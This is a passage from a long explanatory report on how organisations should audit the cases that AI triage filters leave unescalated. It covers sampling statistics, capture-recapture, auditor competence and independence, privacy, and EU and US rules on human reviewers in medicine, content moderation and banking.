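| Patients | Share admitted | Share of admissions the model predicted |
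|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 65% |
| Black | 28.6% | 54% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 49% |

Some of this gap could appear even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. When a group has a lower admission rate, a larger share of its admitted patients may have moderate scores that fall below the threshold. The model also learned to predict whether patients were admitted, which can differ from whether they needed to be. If doctors had wrongly sent some Black patients home, those decisions would count as correct in the data, and the true gap could be larger.

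These explanations call for different remedies. If a score of 0.001 means a 1 in 1,000 chance for one group and 1 in 300 for another, the score is too low for the second group, and the cost rule requires separate thresholds. If the score is equally accurate for both, the cost rule gives one threshold, even though sensitivity will differ between the groups. An organisation could still lower the threshold for the group with more missed cases, but it would be choosing fairness over the lowest total cost, and the person who approves the threshold should say so openly.

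Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decline difficult cases generally improves its average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a model's uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups under-represented in its data.

For some groups, nobody knows how much a filter misses. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, but one test set contained only one such patient and another only twelve. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that the original validation sample for one suicide-risk model had no reported American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

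Language creates similar gaps. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes the first suicide-risk classifier its researchers know of for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic. *AI Triage in Primary Care* reports that evaluations of medical triage software rarely account for dialect, use of several languages or limited English. A filter still gives these patients scores that look as precise as anyone else's.

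### Cases to escalate whatever their score

An organisation can require that certain categories of case always go to an expert. The cost rule supports this when the loss is very large or the score cannot be trusted. If L were $10 million, the line would fall at 1 in 200,000, and even the lower-scoring 95% of the remainder in the invented example would be above it.

Two tests of chatbots show why a score may be a poor guide to suicide risk. *InvisibleBench* (2025) found that four models detected an average of 37% of explicit crisis signals, such as "I want to die", and only 14% of masked ones, such as a mention of stockpiling pills. It concludes that crisis cases need fixed routing rules and cannot depend on a model's judgement alone. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), instructions written for teenage users reduced chatbots' overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the chatbots still failed to respond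 to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time.

Both studies tested chatbots in simulated conversations, so a filter built for detection might do better, and stronger models have replaced those in the 2025 test. A fixed rule has its own weakness, too. A list of phrases would catch "I want to die" every time but could still miss the pills. Categories are therefore more useful if they rely on facts that the organisation already has and the filter may not. For example, a clinic or chatbot company could always escalate:

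- a conversation about self-harm with a user whom it knows to be under 18
- a message in a language for which nobody has measured the filter's sensitivity
- a case that a relative, a pharmacist or a lower-tier reader is worried about
- a new warning sign from someone whose earlier case reviewers closed
- a new symptom in a patient whose medicines have recently changed

The American rule on women with contractions works in a similar way, as do the exclusions in the imaginary district hospital's charter.

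Each category takes experts' time. In the invented example, a category covering 1% of the remainder would add about 9,800 conversations, nearly half as many as the experts already review. At $20 per conversation, it would need to contain about five of the 50 missed cases to pay for itself. A broad category such as "any mention of sadness" would probably not pay for itself, and the extra work could delay review of more urgent cases.

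Some categories can be temporary. If a company escalates every conversation in Levantine Arabic to experts who read the language, it will eventually have enough reviewed conversations to measure the filter's sensitivity and choose a threshold. Other categories should stay because the filter lacks the relevant information. Under the last rule on the list, the tired patient's message would reach a nurse even if the filter classified it as harmless, because the clinic's records show that her tablets have changed.

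## How should the unescalated cases be audited, and by whom?

The rule about new tablets sends the tired patient's message to a nurse only because somebody at the clinic already knew that changing a medicine can cause trouble. Nobody can write such a rule for a kind of missed case the clinic has never noticed. To find those, qualified people have to read some of the cases the filter did not escalate.

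### Escalated cases cannot reveal what the filter missed

In the invented example, the experts receive 20,930 conversations, of which 950 are serious. The company can count the false alarms among these, but it can't calculate the filter's sensitivity, which also depends on how many serious conversations the filter missed. The experts would see the same queue whether the filter missed 50, which would make its sensitivity 95%, or 950, which would make it 50%.

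A company that counts only the cases its experts have confirmed will find that the filter escalated every one of them, and may conclude that it misses nothing. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when only people with a positive test get the definitive examination. A German study of cervical screening, *Inclusion of HPV testing in routine cervical cancer screening*, dealt with it directly. Women with an abnormal smear or a positive virus test went on to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, and the researchers also invited a random 5% of the women who were negative on both tests. (Women who accept such an invitation may differ from those who decline.)

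Social networks have the same difficulty. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) finds that estimating how many removals were correct is statistically simple. Estimating how many violations the software missed is much harder, because somebody has to search through the posts that stayed up.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an expert audits 10,000 random conversations from the remainder, which has 50 missed cases among 979,070 conversations. The expert should expect to find 0.5 missed cases and has a 60% chance of finding none. The audit will most likely come back clean, even though the filter misses 50 people in every million conversations.

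An auditor who finds no missed cases in a random sample of n can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is because, if the miss rate is p, the chance that all n cases are clean is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After 10,000 clean cases, the upper limit is 1 in 3,333, which would still allow for about 290 missed cases in this remainder.

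To show that the rate of missed cases is below 1 in 20,000, the auditor needs to read 60,000 cases and find no misses, which takes 1,000 hours at one minute each. The filter in the example, with a rate of 1 in 19,600, has only about a 5% chance of passing. Even a filter that misses one in 100,000, a fifth of the 1-in-20,000 limit, would fail 45% of the time. Allowing one missed case would make a good filter less likely to fail, but the auditor would then need to read about 95,000 cases.

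Estimating the miss rate takes even more reading. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy"* points out that the margin of error has to be small relative to the rate. To estimate the miss rate to within half its value, an auditor has to find about 15 missed cases, which here means reading about 300,000 conversations.

### Reading where misses are likely

An auditor can find more missed cases by using the filter's scores. If all 10,000 conversations came from the highest-scoring 5% of the remainder, which held 40 of the 50 missed cases, the auditor would read roughly a fifth of that slice and expect to find about eight missed cases. Each would represent about 4.9 missed cases, so eight finds would give an estimate of 39 for the slice.

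That estimate leaves out the other 930,116 conversations. A safer plan divides the reading between the two parts:

| Part of the remainder | Conversations | Audited | Expected finds | Missed cases each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 5% | 48,954 | 5,000 | 4.1 | 9.8 |
| Other 95% | 930,116 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 186 |

To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies the number of missed cases found in each part by the number in the last column and adds the results. Finding four in the slice and none elsewhere gives an estimate of 39, when the true total is 50. The estimate will usually be too low, because the auditor has only a 5% chance of finding any of the ten missed cases in the larger part. If the auditor does find one, the estimate jumps to about 225. The method is right on average, but a single audit's estimate can be far from the true total.

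The 5,000 random readings in the larger part are the only protection against a filter that gives very low scores to serious cases. Suppose an update makes the filter give near-zero scores to 300 serious conversations in one language. None of them would be in the high-scoring slice, but the random readings would have an 80% chance of including at least one. Even if all 5,000 readings turned up no missed cases, by the rule of three there could still be about 560 among the low scores.

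The weights work only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If staff choose cases that look interesting, nobody can say how many others each one represents.

Chen and colleagues used weights of this kind to correct a language model's ratings of clinical AI decisions. They drew 300 of 1,289 simulated patient histories, oversampling those in which the model had flagged a problem, and had clinicians rate every decision in them. The model had rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while the weighted estimate from the clinicians' ratings was 23.5%.

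They also audited their rule of sending only disagreements to senior physicians. Disagreements made up 23% of decisions, and the physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the rest. Their review changed the rating of 2.0% of the sampled decisions between acceptable and unacceptable, or between safe and potentially unsafe. The sample would have been about 106 decisions, so 2.0% is roughly two decisions, and the true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to more than 6%.

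Auditing becomes harder as the system improves. If the company follows the cost rule and sends the high-scoring slice to its experts, only ten missed cases remain among 930,116 conversations. A random audit of 10,000 conversations would then miss all ten about 90% of the time.

### Rechecking normal smears

American laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears that their screening staff read as negative, and must finish before reporting those patients' results. This is a federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274 (eCFR, *Analytic Systems*, version current in August 2026). The selection must be random but also include patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The reviewer may be a technical supervisor, a general supervisor, or a sufficiently experienced cytotechnologist, a member of the profession that does the first reading.

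The technical supervisor also uses the rechecks to set a workload limit for each screener and reassesses that limit at least every six months. No screener may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours.

Like the chart-review quotas for nurse practitioners, the 10% does not depend on a measured error rate. Even a perfect reviewer who rechecked a random 10% of smears would catch only about a tenth of the missed ones. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which rescreening recognised only 30% of missed smears when even the mildest abnormality counted, and none when only more serious ones did. At the 30% rate, a random 10% recheck would catch about 3% of the missed smears.

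A weak recheck also makes a laboratory look better than it is. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and its screeners recognise 80. If it rechecked every negative smear but caught only 30% of the 20 it had missed, it would find six more. It would then calculate its sensitivity as 80 out of 86, or 93%, when the true figure is 80%. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most American laboratories report sensitivities well above 95%, while large blinded studies have found around 80%.

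Concentrating an audit on high-risk patients doesn't guarantee that it will find more errors. In *Rescreening of high-risk HPV positive Papanicolaou tests initially screened as negative*, Narkcham, Mody and colleagues examined 3,618 smears first read as normal from women with high-risk HPV. They concluded that rereading such smears finds little now that laboratories can identify the exact HPV type. All the women had biopsies anyway, so the second reading was not their only protection.

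Laboratories in Wales gave every negative smear a quick second look, which the screening programme set at 60 seconds, instead of fully rereading 10% of them. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, reports that earlier research had found the quick look at least as good at preventing misses. At the American maximum of 100 slides in an eight-hour day, a full reading takes 4.8 minutes, so spending a minute on every slide takes as long as fully rereading about a fifth of them, or roughly twice as long as rereading 10%. But every patient gets some chance of a correction. This could work for a clinic with a few hundred unescalated messages a day, where a nurse could skim them all, but not for a chatbot company with a million conversations.

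### Sampling the discard pile

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which lawyers often find with search terms or software. The other side may suspect that the search missed some. An elusion test checks for this by reviewing a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over.

A court ordered such a test in *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck. According to the decision on FindLaw, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to redo part of its search and then review a sample of the leftover emails. The decision's definition of leftover documents, as quoted by the law firm Sidley, covers those that matched no search term and those that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant.

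The share of relevant documents in the sample is the same measure as the miss rate of the remainder, and it has the same weakness of not showing how much of the relevant material was found. Suppose software discards 90,000 emails and a sample suggests that 0.6% of them, or 540, are relevant. The company found 95% of the relevant emails if it has handed over 10,000 of them, but less than half if it has handed over 500. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to widely used review software, therefore recommends sampling from all the documents, which also estimates how many are relevant in total. The guide notes that government regulators often ask for that estimate.

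Such a sample needs to be large when relevant documents are scarce. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives this as one reason lawyers have turned to elusion tests. But ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that the elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and those they rejected.

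The same applies to triage. An audit of only the unescalated cases would miss the 95 serious conversations that the experts overlooked in the invented example, so the auditor should also review some of the escalated cases that an expert closed.

### Just below a bank's threshold

Banks in the United States must report transactions that look like money laundering. Software raises alerts, and investigators decide which transactions to report. In below-threshold testing, investigators also examine some transactions that did not trigger an alert, to see whether the threshold is too high.

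U.S. Bank ran these tests but ignored the results. It had capped its alerts based on staffing rather than the transactions' risk. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reports in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* that the tests regularly showed the bank should have reported more than 25% of the transactions examined, and sometimes as many as 80%. Employees repeatedly asked for more staff and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests instead. According to a Justice Department complaint, the bank had only 32 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

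The bank later reanalysed six months of transactions, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports. In 2018 its parent company agreed to pay $528 million. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, also penalised Michael LaFontaine, a bank official. Subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping the alerts was dangerous.

Even well-run tests of transactions just below the threshold would have missed the Western Union transfers the bank handled for people who weren't its customers. The bank's monitoring software did not cover those transfers, so they had no scores. An auditor should therefore draw the random sample from a list of everything the organisation handled, not from the filter's log.

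Current American rules leave the size of such tests to the banks. New York's regulation, in the March 2024 version on Justia, requires banks to test their monitoring before and after launch, keep checking whether the thresholds are still relevant, and use qualified people for this work. Federal regulators replaced their own guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is not binding and excludes generative AI, so a bank using a language model as its filter would have to work out its own controls.

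### Estimating misses from two independent looks

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, can also estimate how many serious cases a filter misses. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

Renshaw and colleagues describe a version from a Montreal laboratory. Staff first looked quickly at each of 51,792 smears, usually for 45 to 90 seconds. A different person then read each smear in full without knowing the first result, and a pathologist made the final decision on every smear that either of them had marked.

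Suppose the full readers find 90 abnormal smears. The quick readers had marked 60 of these, plus four abnormal smears that the full readers passed as normal. The quick look seems to catch two-thirds of abnormal smears, so those four are probably two-thirds of what the full readers missed. That means the full readers missed about six, and their sensitivity is 90 out of 96, or 94%. In the real laboratory, this kind of correction gave sensitivities of 85% and 88% in two successive periods, and individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%.

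A chatbot company could compare its filter with reports from relatives, doctors or its own contractors. If they report 40 serious conversations and the filter had escalated 38 of them, its sensitivity would appear to be 95%, but that estimate would rest on a small sample. OpenAI's monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, but if there had been 30 such reports, its true miss rate could still be as high as one in ten, by the rule of three.

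The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch reported and unreported cases. In the earlier example, the filter missed 1% of the plain conversations and 9% of the veiled ones. If outsiders notice only the plain ones, the filter's sensitivity will appear to be 99%, and the company will estimate that the filter missed about ten cases instead of 50. Complaints can make the sensitivity look too low, because people complain more often when nobody helped them.

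Reading a random sample avoids part of this problem, since the conversations are chosen by chance. But the reader may still miss the same veiled conversations that the filter missed.

### Many AI labels and a few human ones

A second model can read the entire remainder, which no human team could do. It will make mistakes, but an organisation can correct for them if it knows how often they happen. *SCARCE* (2026), a method for estimating how often rare failures occur, uses this relationship:

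true rate = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a second model flags 0.1% of the unescalated conversations, or 979. Experts read all of them and confirm that 39 are serious, so the model's precision (the share of flagged cases that are serious) is 4%. If its recall, or sensitivity (the share of serious cases that it flags), is 80%, the unescalated conversations include about 39 ÷ 0.8, or 49, serious ones. The experts reach this estimate by reading 979 conversations instead of hundreds of thousands.

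The weak point of this estimate is the assumed 80% recall. *SCARCE* states that the formula is exact only if precision and recall are the same in the labelled examples as in the population. The company would probably measure recall on serious conversations it already knows about, most of which its first filter caught. If the second model recognises only 40% of the ones the first filter missed, the same 39 finds would mean that the first filter missed 98 cases.

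Recall is also hard to measure precisely. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which uses AI to scan records of other AI systems at work, calculates that 100 known violations would be enough to estimate a scanner's recall to within 8.5 percentage points if recall is around 85%. The main obstacle may be finding 100 violations when they are rare. A company should collect every missed case it learns of, because each one improves this measurement. It should also keep having people read a random sample of the conversations that neither model flagged.

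### Who should do the auditing

The auditor's verdict is the standard for judging the filter and the lower tier, so the auditor must be competent to make the final judgement on a serious case. If assistants audited a queue that other assistants had closed, both groups would probably overlook the same things, and the measured miss rate would be misleadingly low. For patient messages, the auditor should be a nurse or doctor who normally handles the urgent ones, and for threats of violence, someone who assesses them professionally.

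Two experts should independently judge each case that looks like a miss, and a third should settle disagreements. In a study by Chen and colleagues, ten people with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 AI errors and agreed only slightly better than chance on which ones could do moderate or severe harm. At these low miss rates, if an auditor wrongly calls one harmless conversation in 10,000 serious, false alarms will outnumber real misses two to one, and the estimated miss rate will be three times too high.

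The auditor should not see the filter's score or know whether the case was escalated. In Chen's study, the senior physicians could not see the AI's ratings, but they could see the first raters' scores, which may have made them more willing to agree. The German screening study hid more from its independent experts. They received its abnormal smears, those from women with the virus and a sample of its normal ones, all mixed with an equal number of other normal smears. An audit queue could also mix random unescalated cases, high-scoring unescalated cases and some that the filter escalated.

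Auditors, like other readers, can grow careless when positive cases are rare, so the organisation should seed their queue with known positives. At least two Welsh laboratories tested their rapid second look by slipping known positive slides in among the negatives. The share of seeded cases that auditors catch also helps to correct the estimate of how many cases the filter missed. If they catch 70 of 100, the organisation should divide the number of real missed cases they find by 0.7, provided that the seeded cases are about as difficult as the real ones.

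Finally, the auditor must be independent of the people who run the filter. The Federal Reserve's guidance describes "effective challenge" as the work of people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. U.S. Bank's staff had the expertise to find the missed transactions but lacked the standing to get the threshold lowered.

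A pending rule would make the independence requirement more specific. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a proposed overhaul of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes on 7 April. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, a bank could use its own staff or outsiders to test its programme, but the officer who runs it and anyone reporting to that officer would generally not count as independent. Outside testers could not do other anti-money-laundering work for the bank. Comments closed on 9 June, and BDO, an accounting firm, still listed the rule as a proposal in August.

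In a triage system, the auditor should not be the person who approved the threshold, an engineer who maintains the filter or the manager whose budget pays for the expert tier. The auditor could work for the same hospital or company, but should report to its board or to a regulator, and managers should not be able to cancel an audit because they dislike its results. A small clinic without a second team could exchange samples with another clinic, if its patients' privacy rights allow it.

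### What a missed case should trigger

An auditor who finds a suicidal message should send it at once to someone who can help, which works only if the audit happens soon after the case. A quarterly review may measure the miss rate well but come too late to help the people whose messages it finds. The American smear rule avoids this delay by requiring the laboratory to finish the recheck before the patient is told that her result is normal.

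After finding a missed case, the organisation should review earlier ones. When an American laboratory finds a high-grade abnormality or a cancer, it must review all the normal smears it still has from the patient's previous five years. If it finds a significant mistake that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue an amended report. A chatbot company could likewise reread the user's earlier conversations and search for others that resemble the one it missed.

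An audit has to cover more past cases when the filter itself may be faulty. Under the same federal rules, a laboratory whose control samples fail has to re-evaluate every patient result since the last acceptable run. Similarly, if an update has damaged a filter, the organisation should rescore every case the filter has handled since the last satisfactory audit. It can do this only if it has kept the cases and recorded which version scored them.

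The remedy depends on why the case was missed. If it scored just under the threshold, the threshold may need to be lowered. A very low score suggests that the filter doesn't recognise that type of case and may need a new category or further training. If lower-tier staff read the case and closed it, the organisation should review their training and how much time they have.

Since a large system cannot shut down over every missed case, the organisation should decide beforehand how many missed cases an audit must find before the filter is suspended. Finding three in one audit of 10,000 random conversations would happen only about 1.5% of the time if the miss rate were still 1 in 19,600, so three would be good grounds for suspicion. But if the number of missed cases rose from 50 to 200, a single audit would have only a one in three chance of finding three or more. A running total works better,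 because six audits would find about three missed cases at the original rate and about twelve at the higher one.

### Reading people who did nothing to attract attention

In an audit of 10,000 random conversations, strangers read what nearly 10,000 people wrote and find, on average, 0.5 missed cases. Unlike patients who write to a clinic, people who confide in a chatbot may expect nobody to read their messages. If they learn that auditors read unflagged conversations, some may stop mentioning suicide.

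The methods that save auditors' time also protect privacy, because people read fewer conversations. In the high-scoring slice, an auditor reads about 1,200 conversations to find each missed case, compared with 19,600 in the remainder as a whole. With a second model, people might read only the 979 conversations it flags and a small random sample of the others, although the model would still process every conversation.

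Removing names helps too. Chen and colleagues used a local computer to delete the names of patients, clinicians and institutions from hospital records, and to replace dates with the number of days since admission, before any AI model saw the records. They then searched for leftover names with a different set of patterns, so that a flaw in the original rules would not also affect the check. Someone's story can still identify them, though, and auditors cannot send help if they have no way to learn who wrote a message. The organisation could give the key linking messages to names to a separate person, who would reveal an identity only when two experts agreed that somebody was in serious danger. Auditors should not use what they read for any other purpose, such as enforcing minor rules.

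Asking users for consent is fairer to them but makes the estimate less reliable, because those who refuse may include many of the people with the most serious problems. The company should at least publish how many refused.

Privacy rules can also limit which systems an auditor may test. The researchers in Chen's study were not allowed to send text from one of the hospital databases to public AI services, so for those records they could test only models they ran themselves. They point out that the systems hospitals are most likely to buy are therefore the hardest to examine on such data.

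Limiting how many conversations auditors may read also limits what the audit can establish. If a company limits its auditors to 10,000 random conversations and they find no missed cases, it should publish that result and state that as many as 290 missed cases could remain.

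## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

European and American laws contain little about who should review cases that an AI filter did not flag, although medicine has some important exceptions. Lawmakers have focused more on decisions in which someone visibly loses something, such as when a platform deletes a post, an insurer refuses to pay for an operation or a camera flags someone as a suspect. The laws often require a competent person to make or check such decisions.

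### Competence, training and authority

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for high-risk AI systems between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is running. The design must let overseers understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also help them remember that people tend to rely too much on software.

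Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Neither article defines "necessary", names a profession or requires a test. A clinic could claim that an assistant with two days of training is competent to oversee its message filter, and a regulator who disagreed would find little in these articles to support the objection. "Authority" may matter more in practice. U.S. Bank's staff knew that the alert threshold was too high but could not get it lowered, so competence alone would not have met this standard.

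Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to consider it a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. If a company takes eight months to discover that an update damaged its filter, it may already have lawfully deleted the records it needs to find the people the filter missed.

The strictest rule on reviewers concerns remote biometric identification. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to match visitors' faces against a list of banned fans. Before staff turn someone away because of a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. Nobody has to check visitors the software did not match, although a banned fan may be among them. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

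None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic that buys a listed triage system in early 2027 could use it for years without having to meet Article 26.

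The same regulation weakened an existing duty. Organisations had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. Compliance is easier to prove, but there is less guarantee that staff will know enough.

More detailed guidance may follow, because the regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. A standard on quality management became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on human oversight is still a draft, which the German standards body DIN published for comment as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its only heading on reviewers' competence is in the part about remote biometric identification. Other headings cover retrospective review,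 overload and testing for automation bias, so the final standard could help an organisation plan an audit even if it does not specify who should review the cases.

### Which filters count as high-risk?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify as high-risk both a chatbot that judges how urgently someone contacting an emergency mental health service needs help and software that only alerts a call-taker when a waiting call seems life-threatening. The call-taker still decides what to do, but that does not change the classification.

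Providers can claim an exemption for software that performs only a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting school applications by grade. According to the draft, software that scores or ranks cases usually does more than this, so a vendor could not easily claim the exemption for a triage filter. Splitting the filter into several modules would not help, because the Commission would assess them together.

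These duties cover the whole system, including calls it rates as not urgent. Under Article 14, overseers should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They probably could not detect missed emergencies without examining some low-rated calls, but the article does not explicitly require this.

Many filters probably fall outside the list. A chatbot company that scans its own users' conversations for threats does not clearly match any of the listed uses. The draft guidelines also say that a private firm using AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is not acting on behalf of the police. Its software is therefore not high-risk under the law enforcement heading, even though a missed case can be serious. The Commission published the draft for consultation, so the final guidelines may differ.

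### Complaints about posts

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain when an online platform's software deletes a post in error. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. The Act does not define "appropriately qualified". It also lets software make the original decision, and one qualified person could supervise many complaints. Small companies are generally exempt.

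A user who reported a threatening post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff may then become involved in a case the filter missed, but only because another user noticed it. This offers little protection in a private conversation with a chatbot, where there is no other user.

Article 42 requires the largest platforms to publish the qualifications of the moderators who handle complaints and users' reports. They must also publish indicators of their software's accuracy in each official EU language. Article 42 sets no minimum qualification, so a platform that employs one untrained Maltese speaker could comply by disclosing that the moderator is untrained, though the disclosure might embarrass the platform into hiring somebody better.

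### When does a closed case count as a decision?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to almost every organisation that would use a filter on people in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European regulators say in their guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who simply approves every output does not meet this standard.

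Under UK rules that changed in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The law now allows more of these decisions, provided that people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, giving the tired patient's message a low urgency score could be a decision about her if the clinic's software closes every message below a threshold unread. The effect on her could be serious, and the message contains health data.

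The argument is weaker for a chatbot company whose filter does not escalate a conversation. The user did not ask anyone to assess the conversation, so a court might find that the company made no decision. Even in the clinic, a right to ask for human intervention helps only patients who suspect that the software was wrong.

### Who may refuse treatment?

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica reported these figures, from internal documents, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Software picked out treatments that did not match an approved list of diagnoses, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 reviews take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

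Cigna disputed the report, saying the system used simple sorting technology rather than AI and reviewed bills only after patients had received treatment. The doctors had the right licence, but that did not ensure that anyone opened the patient's file.

Concern about automated refusals has since led several states to pass laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers' software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do that, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances. A licence alone is not enough, since a skin specialist may not be competent to judge a request for heart surgery. California already held people who refused care to this standard, and SB 1120 made clear that software could not replace them.

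Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. Arizona's wording addresses batch signing more directly than California's, but a rule about judgement is hard to enforce without records of how long reviewers spend on each case.

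Software may still approve requests. This is reasonable because an approval gives the patient the treatment her doctor asked for, and the insurer bears most of the cost of a mistake. In triage, however, when a clinic's filter finds no problem with a message, the patient loses her chance of reaching a nurse. A clinic that followed the reasoning behind SB 1120 would let its software escalate any message but allow only a competent clinician to close one.

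### Scans that stay in the queue

American rules on triage software for medical scans are a much clearer exception to the pattern. In 2018 the FDA authorised a program that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds any. The authorisation created a category of devices, defined in 21 CFR 892.2080 as software that helps to prioritise scans. A device in this category "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case.

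If the program misses a stroke, a doctor therefore still reads the scan in the ordinary course of work. As with emergency screening, a qualified person still examines a low-priority case, but later, and the delay can do harm. If a doctor takes six minutes per scan and the program moves five other scans ahead of the missed stroke, the patient waits an extra half hour.

The definition limits only what this category of software may do. A company that wanted to clear normal scans without a doctor could ask the FDA to authorise a different kind of device, with evidence for that use. The FDA loosened its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions in January 2026, but scan-reading software is still regulated because the legal exemption that the guidance explains does not cover the analysis of medical images.

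Federal rules also require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, whatever score a program gives it. The physician must be licensed, have specialist training, and have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. Few other laws require a reviewer to have recent experience.

Even so, at Wolfe's rate of 0.4%, 960 ordinary mammograms contain only about four cancers. A physician who read only scans like those that scored 1 to 7 in the MASAI trial would find a cancer about once in 5,000 readings, and so could satisfy the rule for ten years and might find only one. A minimum number of readings does little to maintain a physician's skill if a filter has already removed most of the serious cases.

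### What happens when nothing is flagged

| Rules | Whose competence they address | What they provide when nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or later | People who oversee a high-risk system, and those who confirm a biometric match | Overseers must be able to notice faults, but no one has to read a particular case |
| Digital Services Act | Staff who supervise decisions on complaints | A user who reported the post can complain |
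| EU and UK data protection law | A person able to change a significant decision | Possibly the same protection, if software closed the case on its own |
| California's SB 1120 | The clinician who refuses care | Software may approve the request |
| US rules on scan triage software | No one in particular, because ordinary standards of care apply | The scan stays in the queue |
| US mammography rules | The physician who interprets each scan | The same physician must still read it |

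The pattern holds fairly well outside medicine. When a platform deletes someone's post, they can challenge the decision by complaining or going to court. But a person whose case a filter missed usually doesn't know there was anything to review, so laws that rely on people to complain are least useful for missed cases.

The medical exceptions come from settings where qualified people examined every case before the software was introduced. In American laboratories, for example, qualified staff read every cervical smear, and the law added a recheck of some that looked normal. Regulators could protect those patients by preserving an existing practice. Chatbot companies never had clinicians read every conversation, so regulators have no equivalent practice to preserve.

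Applying the medical rule to them would also be expensive. If the company in the invented example paid a clinician $150 an hour to spend one minute on each of its 979,070 unflagged conversations, the review would cost about $2.4 million. A law for such companies would more plausibly require a qualified auditor to read a sample.

### Thirty-seven documents on oversight

Yorke looked for requirements of this kind in 37 documents about AI in public services, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU ones. The documents include the AI Act itself, guidance for civil servants and the strategies of audit offices. Both groups call for organisations to test AI systems and have people oversee them. But they do not consistently call for reporting on how the software routes cases to reviewers, and this routing limits the mistakes that even the best reviewer can correct.

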